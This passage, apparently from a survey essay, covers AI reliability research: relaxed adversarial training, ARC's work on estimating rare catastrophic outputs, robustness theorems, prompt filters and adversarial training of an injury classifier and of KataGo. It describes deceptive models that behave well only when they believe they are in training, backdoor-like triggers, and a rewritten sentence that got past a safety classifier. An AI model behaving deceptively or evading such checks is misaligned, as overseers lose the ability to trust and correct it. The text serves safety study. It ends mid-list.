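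Transparency means examining how a model reaches its answers. Christiano imagines aliens who use human evolution to breed mathematicians, then give them alien problems to solve. Tests might show that the humans solve every problem faithfully. If the aliens could see inside the humans' heads, they might find that the humans do this only because they expect to die if they don't, and that they would behave very differently if they saw a way to escape.

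Developers who discover such a condition in a model can construct examples of it and train on them. Doing this repeatedly risks removing the failures that inspectors can understand and leaving those they can't. Christiano advises developers to treat even one discovery as a near miss and seriously rework the project, unless they have great faith in their methods.

### Giving the adversary more moves

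Adversarial training and verification are closely related. The adversary searches for one bad input. A developer could prove that there is none by listing all inputs and showing that the system handles each of them well, but that list is exponentially long, and the adversary's search is exponentially hard for related reasons. Christiano proposes letting the adversary choose from a larger set that includes all the real inputs. If the larger set contains no bad inputs, no real input is bad. When this set is well chosen, the search becomes easier and the proof much shorter.

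Suppose that a valve opens only if two parts of a program approve. One approves if at least 60 of 100 input bits are 1, and the other if no two of them are 1. The valve obviously never opens, but a program that simply tried inputs could not establish this. Now let the adversary set each bit to any number between 0 and 1. The condition that no two bits are 1 becomes x_i + x_j ≤ 1 for every pair, which means the same thing for ordinary bits. The adversary has to satisfy all these inequalities and make the bits add up to at least 60. But adding the fifty inequalities

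x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₃ + x₄ ≤ 1, …, x₉₉ + x₁₀₀ ≤ 1

shows that the total is at most 50. Fifty short lines thus replace a list of all 2^100 inputs. This is an instance of linear programming duality. Either some fractional setting satisfies all the inequalities, or some weighted sum of them gives a contradiction, and standard software can quickly find whichever exists.

The extra freedom can also cause false alarms. If the first part of the program approves at 40 ones instead of 60, the valve still never opens, but the fractional adversary can win by setting every bit to 1/2, which satisfies every pair and gives a total of 50. The developer must then find a tighter relaxation or change the system until even the fractional adversary loses. In this example, this kind of certificate works for any threshold above 50 but not for thresholds from 2 to 50, which are also safe.

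Christiano also mentions stronger proof systems. If certificates are proofs in first-order logic, the adversary wins if it finds any mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms and contains an attack. In the sum-of-squares method, the adversary can use a "pseudodistribution", a set of averages that passes certain consistency tests but may not come from any real distribution.

For neural networks, the larger set could include internal states that no known input produces. Researchers call this relaxed adversarial training. The personal notes *low vs high stakes alignment* give the example of an AI that would kill everyone if it received a solution to a certain logical formula. The adversary may be unable to solve the formula, but it can suppose that the AI has received a solution and describe what would follow. The developer can then penalise the AI without having an input that triggers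 the failure. Christiano adds that the adversary's control must be limited, because an adversary that could set internal values freely could make any model fail. The catastrophe checker would also have to judge these imaginary cases, and he leaves open how to build one that can.

### Shah's objections

In the discussion of the 2018 proposals, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that any of them could provide guarantees. Adversarial training has to find every way an agent could fail, because a single missed failure could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Shah thought an adversary with enough extra information might find them all, but that developers would struggle to know that it had.

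He thought the need for a specification was enough by itself to rule out verification, since much of the difficulty of AI safety is that people cannot write down what they want. Verification could in theory transfer guarantees from one model to another, but most methods rely on unlimited, fast access to the specification, and consulting an overseer takes a lot of resources. Christiano replied that if running the specification takes somewhat more resources than running the model, verification should also take only somewhat more.

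Shah then argued that a worst-case guarantee needs orders of magnitude more queries than training, and that the ratio grows as the environment becomes more complex. Christiano answered that this depends on the property being verified. If a random network already has it, or if every network has a close neighbour that does, and if the task itself takes up nearly all of the model's capacity, verification may add little work. Shah agreed that his argument did not establish a clear obstruction.

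The exchange removes a general argument against efficient verification, but it doesn't show that avoiding catastrophe is an easy property in this sense. A random network is harmless because it is incompetent. Developers need the property to hold in a very capable network, so a harmless neighbour is useful only if it keeps that network's capabilities.

### What training must have exercised

Christiano argues for transparency on the grounds that gradient descent improves a part of a network only if that part affects the results on training data. If a ReLU is off on every training input, for example, the gradient for its incoming weights is zero, so training never shapes it to do anything useful. A malign failure requires competence, so it has to use parts of the model that were active in training, but under conditions that make them behave badly. Inspectors can therefore study the model on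 training data rather than in the abstract.

Shah at first took this to mean that models do not generalise beyond their training data. Christiano explained that he meant only that the intelligent parts must do something during training, and Shah withdrew the objection.

The claim plausibly explains where competence comes from, but it rules out less than it seems to. It does not cover backdoors that a dishonest developer plants in a network by other means. In an honestly trained model, the competent part may also be separate from whatever misdirects it. For example, a model might have a planner that is constantly in use and a simple test that determines the planner's goal. If the test gives the same result on every training input, its result on other inputs may be an accident of training, and a wrong result requires no intelligence. Inspectors would see the planner working but would not learn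 which inputs change its goal.

Christiano answers that a model that would fail malignly under some conditions must, in some sense, be testing for those conditions during training, so inspectors could look for the test. He admits that the argument is subtle and easy to get wrong. The argument is also less helpful for a language model trained on much of the internet. Predicting what liars, hackers and fictional villains write uses many of the abilities that a malign failure would need, so inspectors would have to look almost everywhere.

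### Estimating a probability without an example

The Alignment Research Center has the weaker aim of estimating the probability of catastrophe without finding an input that causes one. Given a model M, a catastrophe detector C that outputs 1 on catastrophic actions, and a distribution D over inputs, the task is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x comes from D. If the estimate is a smooth function of the model's weights, developers can also train the model to reduce the estimate.

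The input distribution can come from a red team, a group that tries to make the model misbehave. If the team's methods have a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing a catastrophic input, it will almost certainly find none, but someone could still estimate that chance. The Alignment Research Center hopes to detect deceptive models by making such estimates. A model that behaves well only when it appears to be in training will sometimes misjudge whether it is, so it should have a much higher probability of catastrophe than a benign model, which is very unlikely to arrive at a complex harmful plan by accident. A rough estimate might be enough to tell them apart.

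A later post, the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, shows how knowing a model's structure can reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent. If each holds on one input in a million, the probability of catastrophe is 10^−18. Estimating that probability directly would take about 10^18 samples, while estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about 3 million in total.

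The same approach gives rough answers to questions that nobody can answer exactly in reasonable time. A random input satisfies a clause with three distinct variables with probability 7/8. Treating the clauses as independent gives (7/8)^3, or 67%, for a formula with three clauses. The true figure for the Alignment Research Center's example on five variables is 20 out of 32, or 62.5%. For 500 clauses, the estimate is about 10^−29 and requires no search. But on 100-bit inputs, that probability means about a dozen bad inputs.

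Assuming independence can also produce badly wrong estimates. Suppose one layer of a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes the same function again and outputs 1 if the two answers agree. The output is always 1, but a method that models one layer at a time and cannot follow the function treats the answers as independent coin flips and estimates the probability of a 1 as 1/2. The organisation considers layer-by-layer modelling fundamentally flawed, partly for this reason.

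Accurate estimates for arbitrary networks are also computationally infeasible. The hope is to do well enough on trained networks by using information about how training produced them. For example, treating a formula's clauses as independent gives a sensible guess at how many solutions it has if the formula was chosen at random. The guess is poor if someone selected the formula to have many solutions, but a method that used information about the selection could correct it.

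Even a perfect estimate of the catastrophic failure rate would apply only to the chosen input distribution. If a model failed catastrophically only when given the solution to a particular cryptographic puzzle, and the red team's methods could never produce that solution, the estimate would not include that failure. A uniform distribution over inputs includes every possible trigger, but may give the realistic triggers negligible probability.

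### Rare words from small models

The first systematic experiments used an easily defined event, a language model choosing one particular token (a word or fragment of a word) as its next output. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate how often this happens in transformers with one, two and four layers, given eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code and English words.

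To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2^32 inputs of each kind, about 4.3 billion. They then picked 256 tokens whose probabilities lay between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Each estimation method had a budget equivalent to 2^16, or 65,536, runs of the model, so that random sampling would rarely produce a given token even once. (The rarest tokens appeared only about four times in the 4.3 billion runs, so the reference values for these are themselves uncertain.)

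Wu and Hilton compared two versions of importance sampling as ways to estimate how often a model produces a rare token. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, under which the model produces the token more often, and corrects for the change. If half of the new draws produce the token, and each of those inputs is a million times rarer under the original distribution, the estimate is 0.5 × 10^−6. One version used the model's gradients to favor input tokens that make the output more likely, adjusting each independently of the rest. The other changed the input one token at a time in a guided random walk, so it could find combinations of tokens that work only together.

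The alternative, activation extrapolation, does not need to find an input that produces the token. The main version records the model's internal values just before the output and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and recombines them in every possible way, which turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the fraction of these artificial records that would produce the token.

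Both importance-sampling methods gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, which still beat random sampling. Independent changes worked better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones. This is a mixed result for safety, because importance sampling depends on finding bad inputs, and training against its estimates amounts to ordinary adversarial training. Wu and Hilton point to cases where importance sampling must fail. If a model computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen 256-bit output. Yet the probability of that output is easy to estimate as 2^−256 by treating the function as random.

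The experiments covered only single tokens and inputs whose tokens were independent, while realistic catastrophes involve long sequences of actions. Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a loss that is infinite when the estimate is zero, so they first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in a real deployment. Their loss stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates.

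The choice of loss function can change which method performs best. Wu and Hilton's loss is about 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low but only 1.4 for one ten times too high, which favours methods that tend to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu introduced a method that moves towards the rare event in stages. For example, it can split an event with probability 10^−9 into nine steps that each succeed one time in ten. When errors in either direction were penalized roughly equally, this method beat activation extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalized heavily, activation extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate, a bias that might suit a cautious safety audit.

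### Estimates without running the network

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center reorganised its work around the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output by reasoning from the network's structure, at least as accurately as random sampling can in the same computing time. It calls such estimates mechanistic. It illustrates the difference with a function that has 2^n possible inputs and outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Random sampling gives an estimate of about 1 for the average. A mechanistic estimator that starts from an estimate of 0, with no information about the function's structure, returns 100/2^n, because it does not extrapolate from tested inputs to untested ones.

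The "matching sampling principle" is the unproven conjecture that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the network's own description, that allows a mechanistic estimator to match sampling. To use such an explanation for safety, developers would also have to find it, ideally by building it up during training with no more compute than training itself takes.

The main published result is for untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons with random weights. Their method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the means and correlations of the units' values and some measures of how far those values depart from a normal distribution. It never runs the network on an input. For networks of fixed depth with polynomial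 activation functions, they proved that the method can reach a given small error faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. With four hidden layers of 256 ReLUs, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling did.

The new method had a similar advantage on rare events. Wu and colleagues used it to estimate the probability that a value in the network's last layer exceeds 3, with about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1.8 × 10^−4. At probabilities a hundred times lower than that, the new method's typical error was still under 30%, and it did better than the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower. It does less well on deep networks, and with eight hidden layers at this width, its most detailed version did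 worse than sampling. The comparison also counts arithmetic operations rather than running time, and the current program is often slower than sampling.

Success at estimating a random network's behavior is weak evidence that a method could rule out catastrophic errors in a trained one, because a random network has no learned behavior for the method to miss. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes its result as part of the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a way to update the estimator's information after each step of training, which is needed because the complicated correlations that the present method ignores can become important during training.

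In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center gives a reason for following training from the start. Most cryptographers believe someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a trained network were scrambled this way, studying the finished weights would be hopeless, but an observer could still have recorded each structure as it formed. The researcher admits that the group does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning such structure into better estimates, and says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". In *returning to arc*, Christiano calls this agenda an ambitious bet, and he has returned as executive director to work on it.

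## Whether real data escape the impossibility theorems

The proofs that changing a few bits is enough to cause a misclassification assume either uniformly random inputs or a distribution built to defeat the learner. Real inputs fit neither assumption. An image with randomly chosen pixels looks like static, so photographs occupy a tiny, structured part of the space of possible images, and emails and medical records are similar. This is a good reason to doubt that the theorems describe real data, and measurements on small images support that doubt. But the fact that real inputs occupy a tiny part of the space does not by itself protect a classifier.

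### The bound on the continuous cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, studied images whose n pixel values each lie between 0 and 1, so each image is a point in a continuous cube. They measured a change mainly by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Under the constant-in-the-ball definition they used, even a perfect classifier can have adversarial examples if two classes come close together.

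The theorem applies to any class to which the classifier assigns at most half the cube. Let U be the highest probability density of the class, which is 1 if the class spreads evenly over the whole cube. For a random member of the class, the classifier is either already wrong or changes its answer somewhere within distance ε, with probability at least

1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

The published statement mistakenly has 2π in the exponent instead of π. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) correct this in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*.

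The proof resembles the isoperimetric argument for the Boolean cube. The points that the classifier assigns to other classes fill at least half the cube. A volume of at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε) lies farther than ε from a set that large, and the class has at most U times that much probability there.

In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) consider uniformly distributed inputs divided equally among ten classes. Using a sharper form of the inequality, they calculate that even a classifier with perfect accuracy on unaltered inputs can be made to err on at least 94% of them by changes of length 0.5. In a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, such a change can alter each value by less than 1% of its range.

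The bound weakens quickly as U grows. If the pixel values in a class always lie between 0 and 0.9, and each image has 3,072 values, the class occupies less than 10^−140 of the cube, so U is more than 10^140. The bound then gives no information until ε reaches about 10, which is equivalent to changing every value by about 18% of its range.

However, these images may be no safer. If all the classes spread evenly through the same smaller cube, the theorem applies to that cube, and the changes the adversary needs are 10% shorter than before. An empty bound therefore does not show that a robust classifier exists.

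The way of measuring changes matters too. Ding and colleagues compare two tasks on uniform inputs, with an adversary who can change every value by up to 8/255. If the correct label depends on whether the first value exceeds 1/2, the adversary can alter the answer on only about 6% of inputs. If it depends on whether the average value exceeds 1/2, and each input has 3,072 values, the adversary can alter the answer on at least 91% of inputs.

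Shafahi and colleagues also asked whether larger images are inherently more vulnerable. They enlarged images from MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digits, by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. They proved that the length of change needed to defeat every classifier and the length of the image itself both grow by exactly a factor of b. Enlarging images this way therefore makes the problem no harder. In their experiments, small photographs from the CIFAR-10 set were much easier to attack than enlarged digits with about as many pixel values. They attribute this at least partly to the greater variety of the photographs, which gives a lower U, but nobody knows the true U for either set.

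### Measurements on small images

Other researchers have estimated from samples how much adversarial error a dataset's geometry makes unavoidable. They use the exact-in-the-ball definition, under which an attack succeeds only if it reaches an input that the classifier gets wrong. Among all sets of errors that cover at least a fraction α of images, they look for the one that leaves the fewest images within the adversary's reach.

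Mahloujifar and colleagues made such estimates in 2019 by searching among regions built from boxes or balls. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched among half-spaces, the regions on one side of a flat boundary. Their program finds the directions in which the images vary most and uses them to generate candidate boundaries. It places each boundary so that a fraction α of the images lies beyond it, then counts how many of the remaining images the adversary could push across.

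They checked the method on 784-dimensional normally distributed data, for which theory gives the answer. With α at 5%, the true minimum was 26.0%. The half-space method estimated 26.4%, whereas the earlier method gave 89.8%. For real images, the two methods gave these estimates of the unavoidable robust error:

| Images | Ordinary error assumed | Largest change per pixel value | Estimate of 2019 | Half-space estimate |
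|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1% | 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 5% | 2/255 | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 5% | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 5% | 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 5% | 0.3 | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| SVHN house numbers | 5% | 0.01 | 10.2% | 5.6% |

Apart from sampling error, every estimate is an upper limit, because a different arrangement of the errors might give a lower value. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the true minimum lies between 5% and about 6.3%, so geometry adds at most about 1.3 percentage points to the ordinary error.

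Actual classifiers did far worse. Ding and colleagues cite a 2017 method of training on adversarial examples, which gave a robust error of 54.2% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 10.7% on MNIST at 0.3. The comparison is inexact because the estimates assume an ordinary error of only 5% or 1%, and newer methods may have narrowed the gap. But the difference of almost 48 percentage points on CIFAR-10 is much too large for the spreading of errors to explain.

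Average brightness varies much more among photographs than among random images. If an image's 3,072 values are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, their average has a standard deviation of only about 0.005. Suppose a classifier is wrong on the darkest 5% of these random images. An adversary who darkens every pixel by 8/255, or 0.031, lowers the average by about six standard deviations, which is enough to move nearly every image into that darkest 5%. If the classifier were instead wrong on the darkest 5% of photographs, the same change would cause errors only on photographs that were already fairly dark.

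Prescott and colleagues point out that their estimates do not provide a robust classifier. They have in mind one that is right everywhere outside the half-space, which a learner may be unable to find. The estimates also do not address the concern of Shafahi and colleagues that the classes may lie close together. That distinction disappears if the permitted changes are too small to alter the correct label, as they usually are in these image tests.

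Ding and colleagues rounded every pixel in MNIST to 0 or 1 and trained a network with a provable robust error of 3.00%. With the original grey pixels, the same method gave an error of 37.70%. Rounding makes the task much easier because a classifier can undo any change smaller than 1/2 by rounding again. This doesn't protect against an adversary who turns black pixels white, which is the kind of change that the theorems about flipped bits allow. The half-space estimates likewise limit how much each pixel changes, not how many pixels change.

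### When each class keeps to a small region

In 2023, Pal, Sulam and Vidal worked out conditions under which robust classifiers can exist. According to a summary by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, at least one class must be localized, meaning that nearly all its probability lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of pixel values grows. If the classes are also far enough apart, a robust classifier exists.

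For example, suppose two 100-bit strings differ in 60 places, and each class consists of the inputs within 10 bit flips of one of them. Each class contains only about 10^−17 of all 100-bit strings. A classifier that picks the nearer string still gives the right label after any 19 flips, because the altered input is at most 29 flips from its own class's string and at least 31 from the other.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested for localization in photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and pictures made by ten AI image generators. They fitted a box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images vary, and wrote the volume of the box as e^(−λn). If λ stays above zero as images grow, the volume shrinks at least exponentially. For seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. Even at 0.80, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is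 vacuous unless the adversary can change pixel values by about half their range.

The estimates of λ are less reliable than they look. An image of 96 × 96 pixels has 27,648 values, but the dataset had only 300 original photographs of each kind of seed. To have enough images to fit the boxes, the researchers made at least 30,000 per class by rotating, cropping and otherwise altering the originals. A box around variants of 300 photographs may be far thinner than one around all possible photographs of the same seeds. The box around the whole seed dataset also shrank, with λ reaching 2.31 at 96 × 96, so much of the localization is common to all the classes and does not separate them. The researchers consider it generally intractable to test whether real image classes are far enough apart.

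They instead attacked 192 trained networks, using images from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. For the most robust network at each size, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to make it misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly. From the smallest size to the largest, this change fell by a factor of about 6 for classifying food and more than 20 for identifying the image generator.

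The largest images have 39 times as many values as the smallest, however, so the total length of the change rose by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.7. This is between what would happen if the images were evenly spread, when the required length would stay about the same, and what would happen if enlarging them only duplicated pixels, when it would grow 6.25 times, as in the MNIST experiment.

These results do not show that larger images are inherently harder to classify robustly. A developer can shrink an image from 256 × 256 to 64 × 64 pixels by averaging 4 × 4 blocks, then use a classifier trained on the smaller images. Averaging cannot increase the mean squared change, so an adversary would have to change the large image by at least as much per pixel as the small one. Shrinking would lose some detail and probably some ordinary accuracy. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether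 geometry or the design of neural networks causes the trend, but the fact that images can be shrunk suggests that network design is responsible.

### Two theorems that seem to conflict

The theorem about a single flipped bit shows that almost no concept class is robustly learnable from random examples under every distribution. Also in 2019, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable from random examples under every distribution. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For example, monotone conjunctions on two bits can label the inputs 01 and 10 in all four ways, depending on which bits they require. On n bits, their VC dimension is n. Every class on the Boolean cube is finite, so its VC dimension is finite and both theorems apply to it.

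The two results are compatible because the one-bit theorem uses the exact-in-the-ball definition of robust error, while Montasser and his co-authors use the constant-in-the-ball definition. Suppose the first three bits of every unperturbed input agree, the target outputs the first bit, and the learned classifier outputs the majority of the three. If an adversary flips one bit, the majority still gives the original label, so the robust error is 0 under the constant definition. Under the exact definition it is 1, because flipping the first bit changes the target's label but not the majority.

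The positive theorem, in its simplest form, also assumes that some rule in the class has zero robust error under the constant definition. The rules "output the first bit" and "output the second bit", which make every learner fail when the two bits always agree, violate this assumption, because flipping the bit that a rule outputs changes its answer on every input. A more general form drops the assumption but guarantees only a robust error close to that of the best rule in the class. With these two rules, the best robust error is 1, so every hypothesis meets the guarantee.

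If the permitted changes never alter the correct label, the target has zero robust error and the two definitions coincide. The positive theorem then gives a real guarantee. This does not contradict the one-bit theorem, because its proof relies on inputs where flipping one bit changes the correct label under at least one possible target.

The original proof left open whether robust learning might need a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension. Montasser (August 2026) proved in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* that a number proportional to the VC dimension is enough if some rule in the class has zero robust error. The learner draws many random samples from its training data. For each sample, it finds a rule in the class that is right on every permitted change to every example in that sample, then takes a majority vote among these rules.

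The vote matters because any one of these rules may misclassify some altered version of almost every new example. Rules trained on different samples tend to fail on different alterations, so it is hard to find one altered input that most of them misclassify. For some classes of VC dimension 1, a learner that must return a single rule from the class cannot succeed.

*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, September 2026) proves bounds that are optimal up to constant factors, both with and without the assumption of zero robust error. One version of the learner trains a rule on every subset of the examples and takes the majority vote. If each of m examples is left out of training in turn, an adversary can defeat the resulting vote on the omitted example in at most 60d of the m cases, where d is the VC dimension.

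| Result | Altered input must keep | Assumption | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-bit theorem, 2019 | The target's label at that input | None about the distribution | No polynomial number is enough |
| Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019 | The original label | Zero robust error possible, or comparison with the best rule | At most exponential in d |
| Montasser, August 2026 | The original label | Zero robust error possible | Proportional to d |
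| Hanneke and Shaeiri, September 2026 | The original label | Zero robust error possible, or comparison with the best rule | Proportional to d, as in ordinary learning |

These numbers can still be large. Linear classifiers on 3,072 pixel values have a VC dimension of 3,073, so the figure of 60d gives about 18 million examples for an expected robust error of 1%. The learner also has to find rules that are right on every permitted change, which can be computationally hard. Montasser proved that for some classes the learner must find such rules a number of times exponential in the VC dimension, however many examples it has.

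### Filters for language models

A language model reads text, so a theorem about pixel values does not directly apply to its prompts. *The Defense Trilemma*, a preprint by Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), applies a related argument to filters that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. The paper scores each prompt by how far the model's response departs from acceptable behaviour, and counts a prompt as safe if its score is below a threshold. It proves that no continuous filter, meaning one that rewrites similar prompts in similar ways, can both leave every safe prompt unchanged and make every prompt safe.

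The proof assumes that the score is continuous and that the prompts form a connected space, meaning one that is not split into separate pieces. Suppose that prompts are the points on a line from 0 to 1, the score is the position, and the threshold is 1/2. The filter must leave safe prompts such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. If it is continuous, it must also leave 1/2 unchanged, and 1/2 is not below the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that this is harmless if the model's behaviour at the threshold is harmless. To show that the filter leaves some clearly unsafe prompts unsafe, they must also assume that the score rises steeply compared with how fast the filter can lower it.

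Text does not satisfy the assumption of connectedness, because prompts are discrete strings of tokens, like the strings of the Boolean cube. Every function on such a space is continuous, so a filter can replace each unsafe prompt with one fixed safe prompt and have all three properties. Bhatt and colleagues reply that any finite set of observed scores can be extended to a continuous score on a connected space. But the point where the filter then fails may not correspond to any text a user could send. Although a language model turns tokens into vectors in a continuous space, a user who types text can reach only isolated points of that space.

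They also prove a theorem for finite sets that needs no continuity. If a filter leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every prompt safe, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This restriction is mild, because the filter is meant to replace attacks with harmless prompts. The main drawback is that any system that records attacks has to read the prompts before they are filtered.

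In one experiment, they arranged prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo on a grid by how indirectly each prompt made a harmful request and how much authority it claimed. Of the 82 cells they filled, 66 were unsafe. A filter that could move prompts by one grid step left 55 cells unsafe, while one that could move them by eight steps left none. The theorem does not cover these filters because they make jumps.

Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, which cannot verify whether real prompts form a connected space. They exclude blocklists, filters that reject prompts, and changes to the model's training. In practice, the hard part of filtering text is recognising which prompts are unsafe, which the theorem does not address.

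### Which data face the obstacle

Geometry makes adversarial examples unavoidable when inputs are spread evenly over a cube, or when the density of each class is not much higher than uniform. Few datasets that developers collect are spread this evenly. For the four small-image datasets in the table of estimates, the measurements show that the spreading of errors does not account for most of the robust error of trained classifiers, at least when the adversary makes small changes to each pixel. The evidence for larger photographs is indirect because nobody has established how far apart their classes are.

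None of these studies measured the concentration of text or records, and the small share of the space that such data occupy is not enough to determine whether they escape the theorems. The spam filter, for example, has one bit for each of 100,000 dictionary words. If each word occurs independently with probability 0.2%, a typical email contains about 200 different words. Almost all strings in the cube contain about 50,000 ones, so emails occupy a vanishingly small fraction of the cube.

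But this makes the adversary's task easier. The number of words in an email has a standard deviation of only about 14, so if the filter is wrong on the shortest 1% of emails, deleting about 33 words moves a typical email into that group. With uniform inputs of the same length, the adversary would need about 370 flips to reach the 1% of strings with the fewest ones. Arranging the errors differently would not protect the filter much. If words occur independently, a standard inequality shows that the adversary needs at most about 45 flips on average to reach any set with 1% of the probability.

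Words in real emails are not independent. An invoice and a family letter differ in hundreds of words at once, so an adversary may be unable to reach a filter's errors by changing only a few words. Variation in brightness has a similar effect for photographs. A developer would have to test this by repeating the half-space measurement on real emails and counting the words the adversary changes.

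## Whether training on found failures closes the gap

If geometry explains little of the robust error of trained image classifiers, better training might remove much of the rest. The usual method is adversarial training, in which developers retrain a system on the failures they find. They can rarely confirm that no failures remain. They stop when the search becomes too slow or expensive, and then have to judge whether the system is reliable enough.

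Experiments with a story filter and with Go programs suggest that retraining works well against failures that developers already know about. A new search usually finds more failures, often similar to the earlier ones. Whether that matters depends on how much effort the search takes and what an attacker can do with the result.

### A filter for injuries in stories

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried to keep injuries out of computer-generated fan fiction. A language model generates the next sentence of a story from the previous three. A classifier with 304 million parameters scores the new sentence, and the system discards it if the score suggests that it describes an injury to a character. Paul Christiano had proposed the project, in which a missed injury stood in for a catastrophe.

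Contractors labelled the examples, because people can recognise an injury in a passage but nobody can write a formula for one. The first training set had 166,210 short passages, a tenth of them with injuries. Three rounds of adversarial training then added 1,492 examples that contractors wrote by hand, 12,514 paraphrases by the language model GPT-3, and 4,904 examples that contractors wrote using a program that suggested changes. About 6,400 of the additions contained injuries.

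The final system accepted a sentence only if the classifier's score was below 0.18%, so it rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. Readers still rated its stories about as highly as unfiltered ones. On 100,033 ordinary passages, of which 2,447 contained injuries, the classifier missed two injuries before adversarial training and two after.

The test produced too few misses to detect a moderate change in the failure rate. The 95% confidence interval for a count of two is about 0.2 to 7, so adversarial training may have halved or doubled the failure rate. The researchers would have needed roughly two million labelled passages for each classifier to have a good chance of detecting a halving.

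The effect of adversarial training was clearer when contractors searched deliberately for failures. The average time they took to find one rose from 20 to 44 minutes without the program's help, and from 13 to 26 minutes with it. Examples that fooled the final classifier also tended to fool the earlier ones, which suggests that retraining removed some failures without creating many new ones.

However, a doubling is a small gain for this much work. In Christiano's illustration, every discovery doubled the search time for the next one, whereas here one doubling took about 6,400 failures. If every further doubling took as many, raising the time an attacker needs to find a failure from 26 minutes to about a working year would take 12 doublings and several thousand years of searching, though larger models may learn from fewer examples and programs can search faster than people.

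In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, a podcast interview, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". He said academic work on image classifiers might reach 50% robust accuracy, whereas his team had wanted many nines, such as 99.999%. The team measured both the failure rate and the search time, he explained, because a deceptive model might misbehave in either of two ways. It might misbehave only on inputs containing a clear sign that its training was over, and a search for failures might find such an input. Or it might misbehave at random, so rarely that it would probably pass every test but fail at some point in long use. Only measuring the failure rate on ordinary inputs would detect that, and adversarial training had not measurably improved this rate.

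The team later wrote that it had fallen well short of its aim and that its first announcement had been too positive. After publication, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting program and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave this a 0.10% probability of describing an injury, low enough to let it through. Most of the contractors' examples had been borderline, and the researchers suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the contractors' style. They also blamed the small model and the infrequent retraining, and thought the project gave little evidence about what a better-run attempt might achieve.

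### Superhuman players with a blind spot

The injury classifier was a small model with a limited understanding of stories, so its failures may simply reflect a lack of ability. A lack of ability can't explain failures in Go, where the best programs are much stronger than any person. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, received a two-stone handicap and extra time against the program KataGo in 2026 because humans can no longer compete on even terms. With that help, he won two games out of three.

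In 2023, Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program that beat KataGo in 97% of games, although the adversary lost to human amateurs. KataGo evaluated large ring-shaped groups of stones incorrectly, and the adversary steered games towards such groups and captured them.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether developers could fix this weakness. They expected Go to be an unusually favourable case. An opponent can make only legal moves, and a program that is harder to exploit is also a better player, so robustness need not reduce ordinary performance. The known attack was also simple enough to explain to a novice. But each of the board's 361 points can be black, white or empty, which gives about 10^172 arrangements, so training covers almost none of them.

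They examined three defences and trained new adversaries against each:

- KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions that contained rings.
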